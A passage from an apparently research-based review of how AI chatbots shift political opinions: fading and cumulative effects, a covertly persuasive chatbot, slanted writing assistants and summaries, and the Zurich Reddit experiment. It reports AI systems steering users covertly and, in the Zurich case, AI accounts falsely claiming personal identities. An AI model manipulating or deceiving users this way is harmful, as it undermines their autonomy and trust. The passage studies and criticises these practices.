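| 24 | Almost 0% | 14% | 3% |

A survey after three months would help tell these patterns apart, and three months is also a realistic delay for an election campaign. If the effect fades slowly, a conversation at the start of September would still have about a third of its effect at the end of November. If part of the effect is permanent, only about half that much would remain at the end of November, but some influence would last until the following election.

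The average opinion change can fade more slowly over time even if each person's change fades at a constant rate. Suppose half of the immediate effect comes from people who lose 90% of their remaining change each month and half from people who lose 10%. After one month, 50% of the total effect remains. After ten months, 17% remains, nearly all of it among the people who lose 10% a month. Part of the early loss may also come from the sources of temporary change discussed in the previous section, such as politeness and arguments still fresh in memory.

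This reasoning combines figures from different studies. The one-month figure comes from GPT-4o in the 2025 experiments, and the later figure comes from several newer models arguing about ten issues that debaters had chosen. Nobody surveyed the participants in the newer conversations after a month. If 82% of the effect had remained by then, a constant rate of decline would fit the results. A fast early loss is still more likely, because the only one-month measurement of policy attitudes in Britain showed one, and warmth towards Republicans faded even faster.

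### Why some changes might last longer

The most durable effect on record is a change in a factual belief. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that talking to a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and that the reduction had not shrunk two months later. Hackenburg and colleagues note that two months was the longest follow-up of a persuasive conversation with AI until the contest.

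A change in belief may last longer than a change in policy attitude because a belief can depend on a single piece of information. If a conspiracy theory claims that a document was suppressed, someone who learns that it has been public for decades can recall that fact whenever the theory comes up. Her opinion of a minimum wage increase depends on prices, jobs, fairness and which party proposed it, so one remembered fact affects it less.

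But Kim and colleagues found that changes in people's beliefs about where parties stand don't always last. When a chatbot posing as a fellow party member disagreed with participants, they came to see their own party as 5.4 points further from their position, and 3.9 points of that change remained more than four weeks later. When a chatbot posing as an opponent agreed with them, they came to see the other party as 11.3 points closer, but this change was no longer detectable at the follow-up. One possible explanation is that daily news more often contradicts the idea that opponents agree with us than the idea that our own side is divided.

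Psychologists have also found that opinions tend to last longer when people have examined the arguments carefully. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore thought AI's effects might fade faster than those of human persuaders, since its long, rapid messages leave people less opportunity to think of objections. They found no sign of this, but the human effect was so small by the follow-up that the comparison is weak.

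Crabtree and colleagues found that people who engaged more with the chatbot, or whose main moral values matched its arguments, felt warmer towards transgender people right after the conversation. But among people who felt equally warm at that point, neither engagement nor matching predicted who would still feel warm a week later. A more engaging conversation may therefore produce a larger change without making it fade more slowly. The researchers did not randomly assign engagement or matching, so other differences between participants could explain the pattern.

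Later messages can also shrink the measured effect, either by changing people's minds back or by persuading the control group. Suppose the chatbot tells the treatment group about a study showing that a higher minimum wage eliminated few jobs. Two months later, newspapers report the same study, and the control group's support for a higher minimum wage rises to match the treatment group's. The measured effect is now zero even though the treatment group has forgotten nothing, because the chatbot only told them earlier what they would have learned anyway. In an election campaign, where both sides repeat their best arguments for months, much of the apparent fading could happen this way.

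### Reports of effects that grow

In a few studies, the opinion change grew after the conversation ended. Psychologists call this a sleeper effect, and one explanation is that people forget why they distrusted a message but remember its content.

In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to argue with a chatbot either for their own view or against it. During each of two sessions, people who argued against their own view showed no significant rise in empathy (a general tendency to see things from other people's perspective). Their score rose by 0.58 points, or 0.17 standard deviations, in the two weeks between the sessions. Perhaps they kept thinking about the arguments they had to invent for the other side.

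The evidence for this is thin. The researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, and they call it hypothesis-generating. They examined four periods for each of two groups. If those eight tests were independent and there were no real effects, at least one result this strong would turn up about 21% of the time. The comparison group that wrote essays without AI had only ten people in this analysis. By the end of the second session, the overall change in empathy was not significant. The result also concerns empathy rather than opinion on the issue people had argued about.

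The 2026 study of 53 people's moral judgements reported larger shifts at a later survey than right after the conversation. In a sample of that size, average growth has to reach about 0.27 standard deviations of people's individual changes (1.96 / √53) before researchers can distinguish it from zero, so small studies that find significant growth will tend to exaggerate it. In the follow-ups with thousands of participants, effects on policy attitudes shrank. Moral judgements could behave differently, but growth should not be the default expectation.

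### Television advertising and canvassing

The effects of political persuasion normally fade. In a 2011 paper, Alan Gerber and colleagues reported an experiment from the 2006 race for governor of Texas, in which a campaign randomized when its television advertisements started in different areas and how many it ran. The advertisements strongly affected which candidate voters preferred, but only briefly. By comparison, the effects in the British experiments of 2025 were quite durable, with around 40% remaining after a month.

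Doorstep canvassing has produced longer-lasting results. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported in 2016 that short conversations with canvassers reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Crabtree and colleagues modelled their chatbot on this kind of canvassing and chose the same subject, but could not reliably detect an effect on warmth after one week. This doesn't show that the chatbot's effect faded faster, because its immediate effect was smaller and so many participants failed to return that the interval for the one-week effect still includes 4 points.

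Conversations between people don't always have lasting effects either. Lira Luttges and colleagues cite an experiment in which Democrats and Republicans talked to each other and the benefits had faded by three months. The human persuaders in the 2026 contest, who included professional canvassers, also had no detectable effect after five to ten months, though they could only use text. Researchers could test whether meeting in person makes an effect last by randomly assigning households to a canvasser's visit, a chatbot conversation on the same issue, or neither, and surveying all of them three months later.

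## What happens when people use a chatbot for weeks?

Almost all the evidence so far comes from people who talked to a persuasive chatbot once or a few times. But many people use chatbots every day, and if some influence from each conversation remains when the next one starts, small effects could add up to a large one. The change that many conversations produce over time is called the cumulative effect.

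### How repeated exposures could add up

Suppose each exposure to a chatbot's argument moves opinion by d, and a share r of the accumulated change survives until the next exposure. Right after the second exposure the total is d + rd, and after the third it is d + rd + r²d. After n exposures it is

*total = d × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)*

Because r is less than 1, rⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the total levels off at d / (1 − r). At that level, each new exposure replaces what has faded since the last one.

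In the British experiments of 2025, up to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If 42% remains, r is 0.42 for one conversation a month, and the total levels off at 1 / 0.58, or about 1.7 times the effect of a single conversation. With one conversation a week, less of the effect fades between conversations. If it fades at a constant rate, r is about 0.82 (0.42 to the power of 1/4.35, since a month has about 4.35 weeks), and the total levels off at about 5.5 times the single-conversation effect.

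For the average British effect of 9.4 points, that means 16 points with monthly conversations and 52 points with weekly ones. Daily conversations would produce about 335 points on a 100-point scale, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong.

### Why the sum could be too high or too low

The formula assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first. By then the person has probably heard the chatbot's best arguments, and she also has less of the scale left to move along. Suppose instead that average opinion starts at 50 and each conversation closes the same share of the remaining distance to 100. The first conversation covers 9.4 of the 50 available points, or 18.8%, and the total levels off at

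*9.4 / (1 − 0.812r)*

This gives 28 points for weekly conversations and 45 for daily ones. These are still very large effects, so the limited room on the scale isn't enough to refute the argument.

The formula also leaves out influences that could weaken the effect. People hear opposing arguments from friends, newspapers and other chatbots, and they may come to distrust the chatbot itself. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT for three rounds about an economic misconception they held. A short message saying that the model was biased against the participant's party reduced persuasion by 28% compared with a neutral message. Someone who notices after a few weeks that her chatbot always takes the same side might similarly discount its arguments.

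Other errors make the sum too low. The 42% that survives the first month may fade more slowly after that. If it shrinks by 11.5% a month, as in the slow-fading example in the previous section, the combined effect of monthly conversations levels off at 1 + 0.42 / 0.115, or about 4.7 times the effect of one conversation, instead of 1.7 times. If 14% of each effect never fades, the total given by the formula has no upper limit. Later conversations might also persuade more than the first if people come to trust the chatbot.

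Plausible assumptions therefore give cumulative effects ranging from small to huge. Researchers can only narrow this range by giving people a chatbot for weeks and measuring their opinions at the end.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argues covertly

Kalla tested this in a preregistered experiment with 3,160 participants and a custom-built chatbot. He randomly assigned some participants to a version that argued against their prior view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

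Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, these effects would be about 0.9 and 9 points. The open conversation was therefore about as effective as those in the British experiments, so it is unlikely that the covert chatbot failed because the participants were unusually hard to persuade or because opinions on the policy were unusually hard to change.

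Kalla also reports the effects on a yes-or-no question about the policy, which were 1 percentage point for the covert chatbot and 21 for the open conversation. The open conversation was about 11 times as effective in standard deviations, but 21 times as effective in percentage points. Rounding explains some of the difference, because the 1-point effect could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, which puts the ratio between about 14 and 43. The two measures also needn't agree. If attitudes followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations could move at most about 14% of people across any dividing line. A rise of 21 percentage points suggests that many people were close to changing their answer, or that the yes-or-no question measured something slightly different.

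Neither ratio is precise. If each group had a third of the participants and everyone answered the final survey, the standard error of the difference between two groups would be √(2 / 1,053), or about 0.044 standard deviations. The 95% interval around the covert effect would then run from about −0.05 to 0.12. Adjusting for participants' first ratings would narrow it to about −0.02 to 0.09 if those ratings had a correlation of 0.8 with the final ones. An experiment of this size can't distinguish an effect of 0.034 from zero, but it can rule out an effect near 0.36.

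The covert chatbot's effect was also far smaller than the simple formula predicts for repeated open persuasion. With eight weekly exposures, each as effective as the open conversation, and r at 0.82, the formula predicts a shift of 4.4 × 0.36, or about 1.6 standard deviations, which is about fifty times the shift the covert chatbot produced.

### Were the arguments rare or weak?

The average may be this small because the economic policy hardly ever came up, so few people read any arguments about it. Or the policy may have come up often, but the covert arguments changed few minds. In the terms Chen and colleagues take from Zaller, people may have failed to receive the message or failed to accept it.

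An average effect of 0.034 standard deviations is compatible with very different effects on the people who raised the topic. The shares in this table are invented.

| Share of users who raise the topic | Effect on those users (SD) | Average effect on all users (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.34 | 0.034 |
| 25% | 0.136 | 0.034 |
| 50% | 0.068 | 0.034 |
| 100% | 0.034 | 0.034 |

If only one user in ten raised the topic, covert persuasion worked about as well on those users as an open conversation would have. The average effect would then be higher for policies that people discuss more, such as one that dominates the news before a referendum. If everyone raised the topic, more discussion would make little difference, because people already had plenty of chances to be persuaded and weren't.

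To tell these cases apart, researchers can compare people who raised the topic with the covert chatbot to people who raised it with the unmodified one. The two chatbots behave alike until the topic first comes up, so the two sets of people should be similar. If 10% of users raised it, there would be about 105 such people in each group, and the standard error would be about 0.14 standard deviations, which is precise enough to distinguish an effect of 0.34 from zero. Comparing people within the covert group who did and didn't raise the topic wouldn't tell the cases apart, because people who ask a chatbot about economic policy probably differ from the rest, for example by following the news more closely.

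### Do survey experiments overstate the risk?

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots can't force their users into openly persuasive conversations. This contrast between laboratory and field is more credible because Kalla has found large effects himself. He was an author of the survey experiments by Chen and colleagues in which chatbots outperformed a campaign advertisement.

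The experiment is also better evidence than the lack of signs of persuasion in politics, which Tadepalli cites, because Kalla knew which people had the persuasive chatbot and could compare them with a control group.

The conclusion is well supported if it means that the effect of an assigned conversation shouldn't be generalized to everyone who uses a chatbot, but less so as a claim about the total risk. Chatbots can't force people to debate economic policy, but some people ask for a debate or ask which candidate to support. If about 9% of users chose to have one openly persuasive conversation, and it affected them as much as it did Kalla's participants, the average effect across all users would match that of the covert chatbot (0.09 × 0.36 ≈ 0.03). Estimating the risk from open persuasion therefore also requires knowing how many people would accept such a conversation.

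Several other differences could also contribute to the gap. The open conversation concentrated on one subject, while the covert chatbot had to fit its arguments into answers to other requests without making the persuasion obvious. The open conversation also came at the end, after participants had used an unmodified chatbot, so a survey immediately afterwards would include the part of its effect that usually fades within weeks. If 42% of the effect remained a month later, it would be 0.15 standard deviations, or about four times the covert effect instead of the original eleven.

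### What a longer or broader slant might do

The effect after a year would depend on how quickly opinion change fades. If it fades at the constant rate in the first example and users meet the arguments about once a week, the effect would reach 80% of its maximum after eight weeks, before eventually levelling off at about 0.04 standard deviations. If nothing faded and every eight weeks added as much as the first eight, the effect would reach about 0.22 standard deviations after a year. On a scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, these effects would be 1 point and 5.5 points. The higher figure is unlikely because some fading is nearly certain, but eight weeks of data can't rule out an effect of several points after a year.

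A chatbot could also lean the same way on many policies. People would then encounter its arguments more often, and the effects might combine. Suppose it moves attitudes on each of 20 policies by 0.034 standard deviations toward the same party's position, and answers on any two policies have a correlation of 0.2. Averaging a person's answers gives a rough measure of her overall political position. These averages vary only about half as much as answers to a single question, because many people who are unusually right-wing on one policy are closer to the middle on another. Relative to how much people differ, the same shift is therefore about twice as large, or 0.07 standard deviations. This is still small, but voters choosing between parties care about more than one policy, so their overall positions matter more for an election than their views on any single issue.

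Kalla's covert chatbot always argued against its users' prior views. Commercial chatbots may instead lean towards a user's views as they learn more about that user. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit in which 160 Americans asked their own ChatGPT accounts the same election questions with memory of past conversations switched on and off. With memory on, the answers leaned slightly further towards the user's party, by 0.10 standard deviations. The results are preliminary, and the audit measured ChatGPT's answers, not their effect on users' opinions. But someone who gets slightly more agreeable answers for years may become more certain of her views or less willing to consider others, and a test of whether a chatbot can change people's minds would miss both effects.

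### Daily conversations and attachment

People might also respond differently to a chatbot they have come to rely on. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested how such relationships develop by asking 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of these, 89% completed the study.

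The researchers adjusted the internal activity of the model Llama-3.1-70B to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned each participant to one version and to either personal and emotional topics or debates about British policy. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered a final survey a month later, which let the researchers separate the effects of repeated use from those of a single conversation.

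In the first session, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 0 to 100 scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. They rated the warmer and colder versions about equally helpful, and those ratings changed little over the month. Participants' sense that the AI understood them fell by 1.7 points a week across all versions, yet their sadness when conversations ended rose by 1.9 points a week.

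This makes it hard to predict whether an argument would work better in the fourth week than in the first. Persuasion should weaken with time if it depends on how much people enjoy the conversation, but it could grow if it depends on how attached they are. The topic seems to matter too. Kirk and colleagues measured reliance partly by asking whether people acted on the AI's advice or used information from it. In the first week, people who discussed emotional topics scored 7 points higher on reliance than people who discussed policy. The gap was 10 points in the fourth week. A chatbot may therefore have more influence over people who confide in it than over people who discuss policy with it, but the trial measured reliance rather than persuasion.

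In the survey before the trial, 33% of participants said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, although only 4% did so daily. Most of these people had used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT rather than companionship products.

After four weeks, participants' beliefs about whether AI is conscious had also shifted. Sustained use can evidently change some opinions, but this one is about what participants had been talking to every day, so it may be easier to change than an opinion about the minimum wage. Researchers could use the same design to measure cumulative persuasion by having one group hear a policy argument on 20 days and another hear it on one day, then surveying both at the end of the month.

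### Weeks with a voter guide or a news feed

Few randomised experiments last for weeks and measure political opinions, and other studies of similar length differ from Kalla's in what they measured or what people used. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher surveyed California voters three times in the weeks around the November 2024 referendums. They randomly assigned participants to answer questions about the ballot measures using either a chatbot with access to the official voter guide or an ordinary digital version of the guide. The chatbot helped people answer in-depth questions, which tested their knowledge rather than their opinions.

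Social media is a closer comparison for slow influence on opinion. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid active American users of X to use one of two feeds for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 participants completed the final survey. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed reordered these posts and added others from accounts the user didn't follow. The researchers found that the algorithm promoted conservative content.

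Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed moved a combined measure of policy attitudes and views on current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). This was about three and a half times the effect of Kalla's covert chatbot, but both estimates are uncertain enough that the true effects could be similar. The feed affected many topics at once, including which policy areas people prioritized, while the chatbot argued about one policy when a user raised it. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on party identification.

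Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The researchers found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activist accounts, and people kept following them after returning to the chronological feed. Experiments with chatbots could have a similar problem. If years of use have already shaped people's views, taking the chatbot away for a few weeks might not change them, and researchers would find no effect even though the chatbot had influenced people earlier. Researchers would learn more from people who are about to start using a chatbot, but they are becoming harder to find.

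Comparing a modified chatbot with an unmodified one also misses any influence the two share. If both lean the same way on a subject, their users' opinions move together and the difference between the groups is zero. Kalla's experiment therefore measures what the hidden instructions added, not an ordinary chatbot's own influence on its users.

### Why small effects need very large experiments

Researchers usually want an experiment to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. For two equal groups and an effect in standard deviations, the required sample is

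*people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / effect² ≈ 15.7 / effect²*

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the formula squares the effect, detecting an effect one-tenth as large requires 100 times as many people.

With a good measure of opinion at the start, researchers need only 1 − ρ² times as many participants, where ρ is the correlation between first and final ratings. Dropout raises the number they have to recruit, by 25% if a fifth of participants leave. The table applies these adjustments to three of the effects above.

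| Effect to detect | People per group, final survey only | With first ratings (ρ = 0.8) | With first ratings, if 20% drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 SD (one open conversation) | 120 | 44 | 55 |
| 0.12 SD (switching on X's algorithm) | 1,090 | 390 | 490 |
| 0.034 SD (eight weeks of covert persuasion) | 13,600 | 4,900 | 6,100 |

Detecting an effect as small as the covert one would therefore take about 27,200 people in two groups without first ratings, or 12,200 with first ratings, allowing for a fifth of participants dropping out. At a hypothetical $40 per person for eight weeks of participation, that would cost about $0.5 million to $1.1 million. An experiment on a single conversation needs fewer than 250 people, even without first ratings, and takes an afternoon. These differences largely explain why researchers have published so many single-conversation experiments.

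First ratings also help less in a long study. Over eight weeks, opinions change for reasons unrelated to the experiment, so the correlation between first and final ratings will probably be lower than in a 20-minute survey. If the correlation fell from 0.8 to 0.6, the sample needed to detect the covert effect would rise from 4,900 to about 8,700 per group.

### People who leave or use something else

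Uneven dropout can distort a long study just as it can a short one. In the experiment on X, 22.7% of people who had to change feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9% of those who kept the feed they already had. Gauthier and colleagues checked that this difference did not explain their results. A chatbot that argues with its users could easily cause a larger difference in dropout.

Participants who stay in the study can also take their questions to ChatGPT or a web search instead of the custom-built chatbot researchers asked them to use. If half of the relevant questions go to another chatbot, the measured effect will be about half as large, and detecting it will require four times as many people. If the effect shrinks from 0.034 to 0.017, for example, a study without first ratings would need more than 54,000 people per group.

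On X, 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and the figure was 89% among the smaller number tracked by a browser extension. If the remaining 15% in each group used the other feed throughout, the groups would differ in exposure by 85 − 15 = 70 percentage points. Dividing the measured effect of 0.12 standard deviations by 0.70 would then give an effect of about 0.17 standard deviations on people who used the feed they were assigned. Researchers could make the same correction for chatbots if they knew what else participants used, but few participants would want to share all their conversations.

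Whether to make this correction depends on the research question. People who use several chatbots during a study probably do so outside it as well, so the uncorrected effect is a better estimate of how one slanted chatbot would influence them. The corrected effect is more relevant to a future in which most people rely on a single assistant.

### Consent to covert persuasion

It is hard to ask participants for consent in a study of covert persuasion, because asking would reveal the persuasion. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView without asking users for consent. On this Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The system tailored its replies to each user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which it guessed from their earlier posts.

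Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the forum's moderators later released. In 43% of them, the AI claimed a personal identity or experience, such as a profession. The Zurich researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators told users in April. Reddit banned the accounts, its chief legal officer called the researchers' conduct "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the lead researcher received a formal warning. Jaidka and Ahmed describe the experiment as discontinued and halted, but by their own chronology it ended before anyone outside the team knew about it, so the backlash came too late to protect the people in it. The backlash did lead the team to withdraw its paper.

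The study lasted four months but provides little evidence about long-term influence. The AI posted 1,532 comments across 1,515 discussions, so it almost always commented only once per discussion. Users could award a "delta" to a comment that changed their view, but this records an immediate reaction, like the second rating in a survey experiment. The design could not have measured a cumulative effect, even without the ethical objections.

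Researchers can run long studies with consent. Kirk and colleagues obtained consent and ethics committee approval, and monitored participants' welfare throughout. For a study of covert persuasion, people could agree to use a research chatbot whose answers may vary in ways that researchers will explain afterwards. This is a compromise, because knowing about the research might make participants more guarded or less inclined to discuss politics. Debriefing may also undo less of the chatbot's influence than it would after a ten-minute survey. Over eight weeks, someone might repeat the chatbot's arguments to her family or vote on the basis of them, and debriefing can't reverse those actions.

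Detecting a smaller effect requires a larger sample, so researchers have to deceive more people, though they are likely to do less harm to each one. Some questions don't require deception. Researchers could randomly assign willing ChatGPT users to keep its memory on or off for several months, then compare the two groups' opinions at the end. Participants would know what had changed, and the study would test a feature that many people already use.

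## Can a chatbot shift opinion without arguing for anything?

Nearly every chatbot in the experiments so far had instructions to change people's minds, including Kalla's covert chatbot, which hid that aim. Most people use chatbots for more ordinary things, such as an account of a historical event, a summary of the news or help with a letter. The text they get back can still influence them in at least three ways.

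Unprompted slant is a lean in a model's ordinary answers that nobody instructed it to have. It can come from the text the model learned from, or from later training, when a developer shapes the model's behaviour.

Framing can work by leaving things out. Suppose the woman in the earlier example asks what a higher minimum wage would do. One accurate answer might cover only the jobs that employers could cut, and another might cover only the workers who would earn more. Checking the answers claim by claim, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with their transcripts, would reveal no errors in either.

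A chatbot can also set the agenda, like the one in the earlier example that turned every question about the economy towards inflation. An agreement scale can detect the effects of slant and framing but can easily miss this kind of influence.

### Writing assistants with a hidden preference

Early evidence came from a study of software that finishes people's sentences. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. The others wrote with an assistant, based on OpenAI's early model GPT-3, that suggested a continuation whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant favour one side.

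People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue in its favour, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. The assistants also affected people's opinions. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The effects on opinion were 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, compared with 0.36 for Kalla's openly persuasive conversation.

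Most participants didn't notice the slant. Only 10% of those who agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. This matters because people seem to resist a chatbot they believe to be biased. When DiGiuseppe and Robison gave people a strong warning that the model was biased against their party, 22.1% reversed their view of an economic misconception, compared with 34.4% of those who got no warning.

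The influence also didn't look like ordinary argument. The posts differed from the first sentence onwards, whereas they should have drifted towards the assistant's view as reasons accumulated if the suggestions had worked by supplying good ones. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people may partly infer their opinions from their own behaviour, including what they have just written, but they couldn't establish the mechanism. The experiment shows what a deliberately one-sided assistant can do, but it didn't test an ordinary one.

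An ordinary assistant might instead make people's writing less opinionated. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a trial in which 100 people wrote essays with or without access to a language model. Extensive use of the model came with a 70% change in the essays' stance, from for or against to neutral. The trial randomised access, but people with access presumably chose how much to use the model, so those who let it write most of the essay may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

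### Chat partners with a lean

*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models would influence voters without being told to persuade them. They had 935 registered American voters discuss the presidential candidates with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4 for five exchanges. Joe Biden's lead over Donald Trump among the participants widened from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

That is a before-and-after change, with the weaknesses described earlier. Potter and colleagues also found that, among initially neutral voters, those who received more Biden-leaning answers moved further towards Biden. This suggests that the answers may have shifted opinion, but a chatbot's answers depend on the questions. A voter who was already warming to Biden might have asked about his achievements and received a friendlier reply.

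Randomly assigning the slant avoids this problem. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), participants talked with a liberal, a conservative or a neutral model. Those given a slanted model were more likely to move in its direction than those given the neutral one, even when the slant opposed their own party. Republicans given the conservative model were an exception, probably because they already agreed with it and had little room to move. Participants also divided public money among safety, veterans, education and welfare. For Democrats, six of the eight comparisons between a slanted model and the neutral one were statistically significant.

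On topics that liberals tend to support, the neutral model in that study moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction, and the deliberately liberal model moved them no further. A researcher who compared only those two models would have concluded that the liberal one had no influence. The neutral model's own effect is less certain, because thinking about the topic might also have moved people.

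Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, 2025) measured the political positions of 43 models by comparing them with legislators, judges and a national sample of Americans. In a preregistered experiment, they then randomly assigned voters to discuss a policy issue with a model. The voters moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards the model's measured position, which the researchers describe as at least as large as the effect of professional campaign advertising.

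### Which way the models lean

An estimate like this depends on measuring the model's position correctly, but the measurement can change with how the prompts are written. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) tested Grok 4.3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, with prompts built in different ways. For one kind of request for information about immigration, Grok's average lean was −0.08 when the researchers filled in a fixed template and −0.24 when a language model wrote the prompts. For another kind, the lean was 0.14 with templates and zero with model-written prompts. A single score for a model's politics may therefore reflect the choice of test prompts as much as the answers that users receive.

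Early audits of language models mostly found a lean to the left. *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral* (2024) analysed the vocabulary of several models' news summaries and found a consistent lean towards Democratic perspectives on all five topics.

The direction can vary from one model to another, though. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, compared 1,394 pairs of articles about members of government, one from Wikipedia and one from Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Grok writes. Four language models acted as judges, and all four, including Grok, rated Grokipedia less neutral. Its articles were particularly favourable to politicians on the economic right and less favourable to socially liberal ones, while Wikipedia's favoured social liberals. The judges may be biased too, although favouritism towards its own encyclopedia can't easily explain Grok's rating.

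### Accurate summaries of two historical events

Few experiments test what an ordinary model's slant does to readers when nobody is discussing politics with them. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports one, with 1,912 people chosen to match the American population on several characteristics. Everyone read summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and of a 1968 campaign in which students demanded courses on the histories and cultures of people of colour.

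The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of the summaries. The first came from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o wrote the other three. For the default version, the researchers told the model only to act as a historian and teacher. For the other two, they gave it liberal or conservative opinions to write from. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. After each summary, participants answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

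| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

A difference of 0.10 on this scale equals 2.5 points on a 0–100 scale. That is much smaller than the 9.4-point average in the British experiments, but those participants spent nine minutes with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. The default summary had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal one. According to further analyses by Shu and colleagues, GPT-4o also tended to frame similar events in a liberal way, even with simpler instructions.

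The default effect is also the least secure of the three. When Shu and colleagues analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summary made no significant difference in any group. Small groups could explain this. If each contained a third of the participants, an effect of 0.10 would reach significance only about one time in four. But a Bayesian analysis, which can measure support for the absence of an effect, moderately favoured no effect in each group. The overall comparison didn't adjust for readers' ideology, so if the default summary's readers happened by chance to include a few extra liberals, that could also produce a difference overall and none within the groups. The result for the liberal summary is much firmer, because its effect was about 0.2 in all three groups.

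Wikipedia is a sensible comparison, because many people who ask a chatbot about history would otherwise have looked there. But 0.10 is the difference between two texts, so it doesn't measure how far either moved readers from their earlier opinions. And if Wikipedia favours social liberals, as Vlahos and colleagues found for its articles on politicians, matching Wikipedia wouldn't make a summary neutral.

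### Could modest effects compound?

In *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Yale University's announcement of the study, senior author Daniel Karell says the effects "are modest but could compound" for people who often ask chatbots for facts. The journal article doesn't make this claim, and the experiment didn't test it. Each participant read both summaries in one session and answered immediately, so the results can't show how much of the effect lasts or whether a second slanted text adds to it.

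The effects would compound only if the shifts lasted and later answers pushed the same attitude in the same direction. Someone who reads about the Seattle strike today may not read about labour relations again for a year. Compounding is more plausible if answers on many topics shift the same general outlook, for example if accounts of strikes, protests and court cases all make a reader slightly more sympathetic to people who challenge authority.

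Kalla found a small effect after eight weeks, but his experiment didn't measure an ordinary chatbot's own influence, so it neither supports nor refutes Karell's remark, which is a reasonable hypothesis. Researchers could test it by randomly assigning people to read two, ten or fifty default summaries over several weeks, then asking their opinion on a related issue that none of the summaries covered.

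### One-sided answers in online search

Search engines now show many people an AI summary they didn't ask for. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary, and others had one that stressed either the benefits or the harms.

Summaries that stressed benefits made attitudes 0.25 standard deviations more favourable than no summary did, and those that stressed harms made them 0.27 less favourable. Two people who searched for the same thing but saw different summaries could end up about half a standard deviation apart. Effects on support for policies were weaker. The harm summaries reduced support by 0.23 standard deviations, and the benefit summaries raised it by a non-significant 0.04. The difference in strength between these two effects wasn't significant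 either, so the results don't show that only harm summaries change views on policy.

A harm summary at the top of the page moved attitudes 0.17 standard deviations further than one in the middle, but the difference for benefit summaries was not distinguishable from zero. Benefit summaries had more influence on people who knew less about the issue.

*AI-Supported Information Seeking* reports a similar pattern for ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates in order of preference. Participants received search results slanted for or against the system, in a neutral or flattering tone. The slant strongly affected their attitudes, and flattery had a smaller, separate effect. Participants who had already heard of ranked-choice voting were harder to influence.

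The two studies found opposite effects of trust in AI. In the search experiment by Xu and colleagues, people who trusted AI more were generally easier to influence, while in the voting experiment prior trust made people less susceptible to slanted content. The voting experiment also measured a separate belief, roughly that machines are objective and accurate, which did make people more susceptible. The results may conflict because the two studies defined trust differently.

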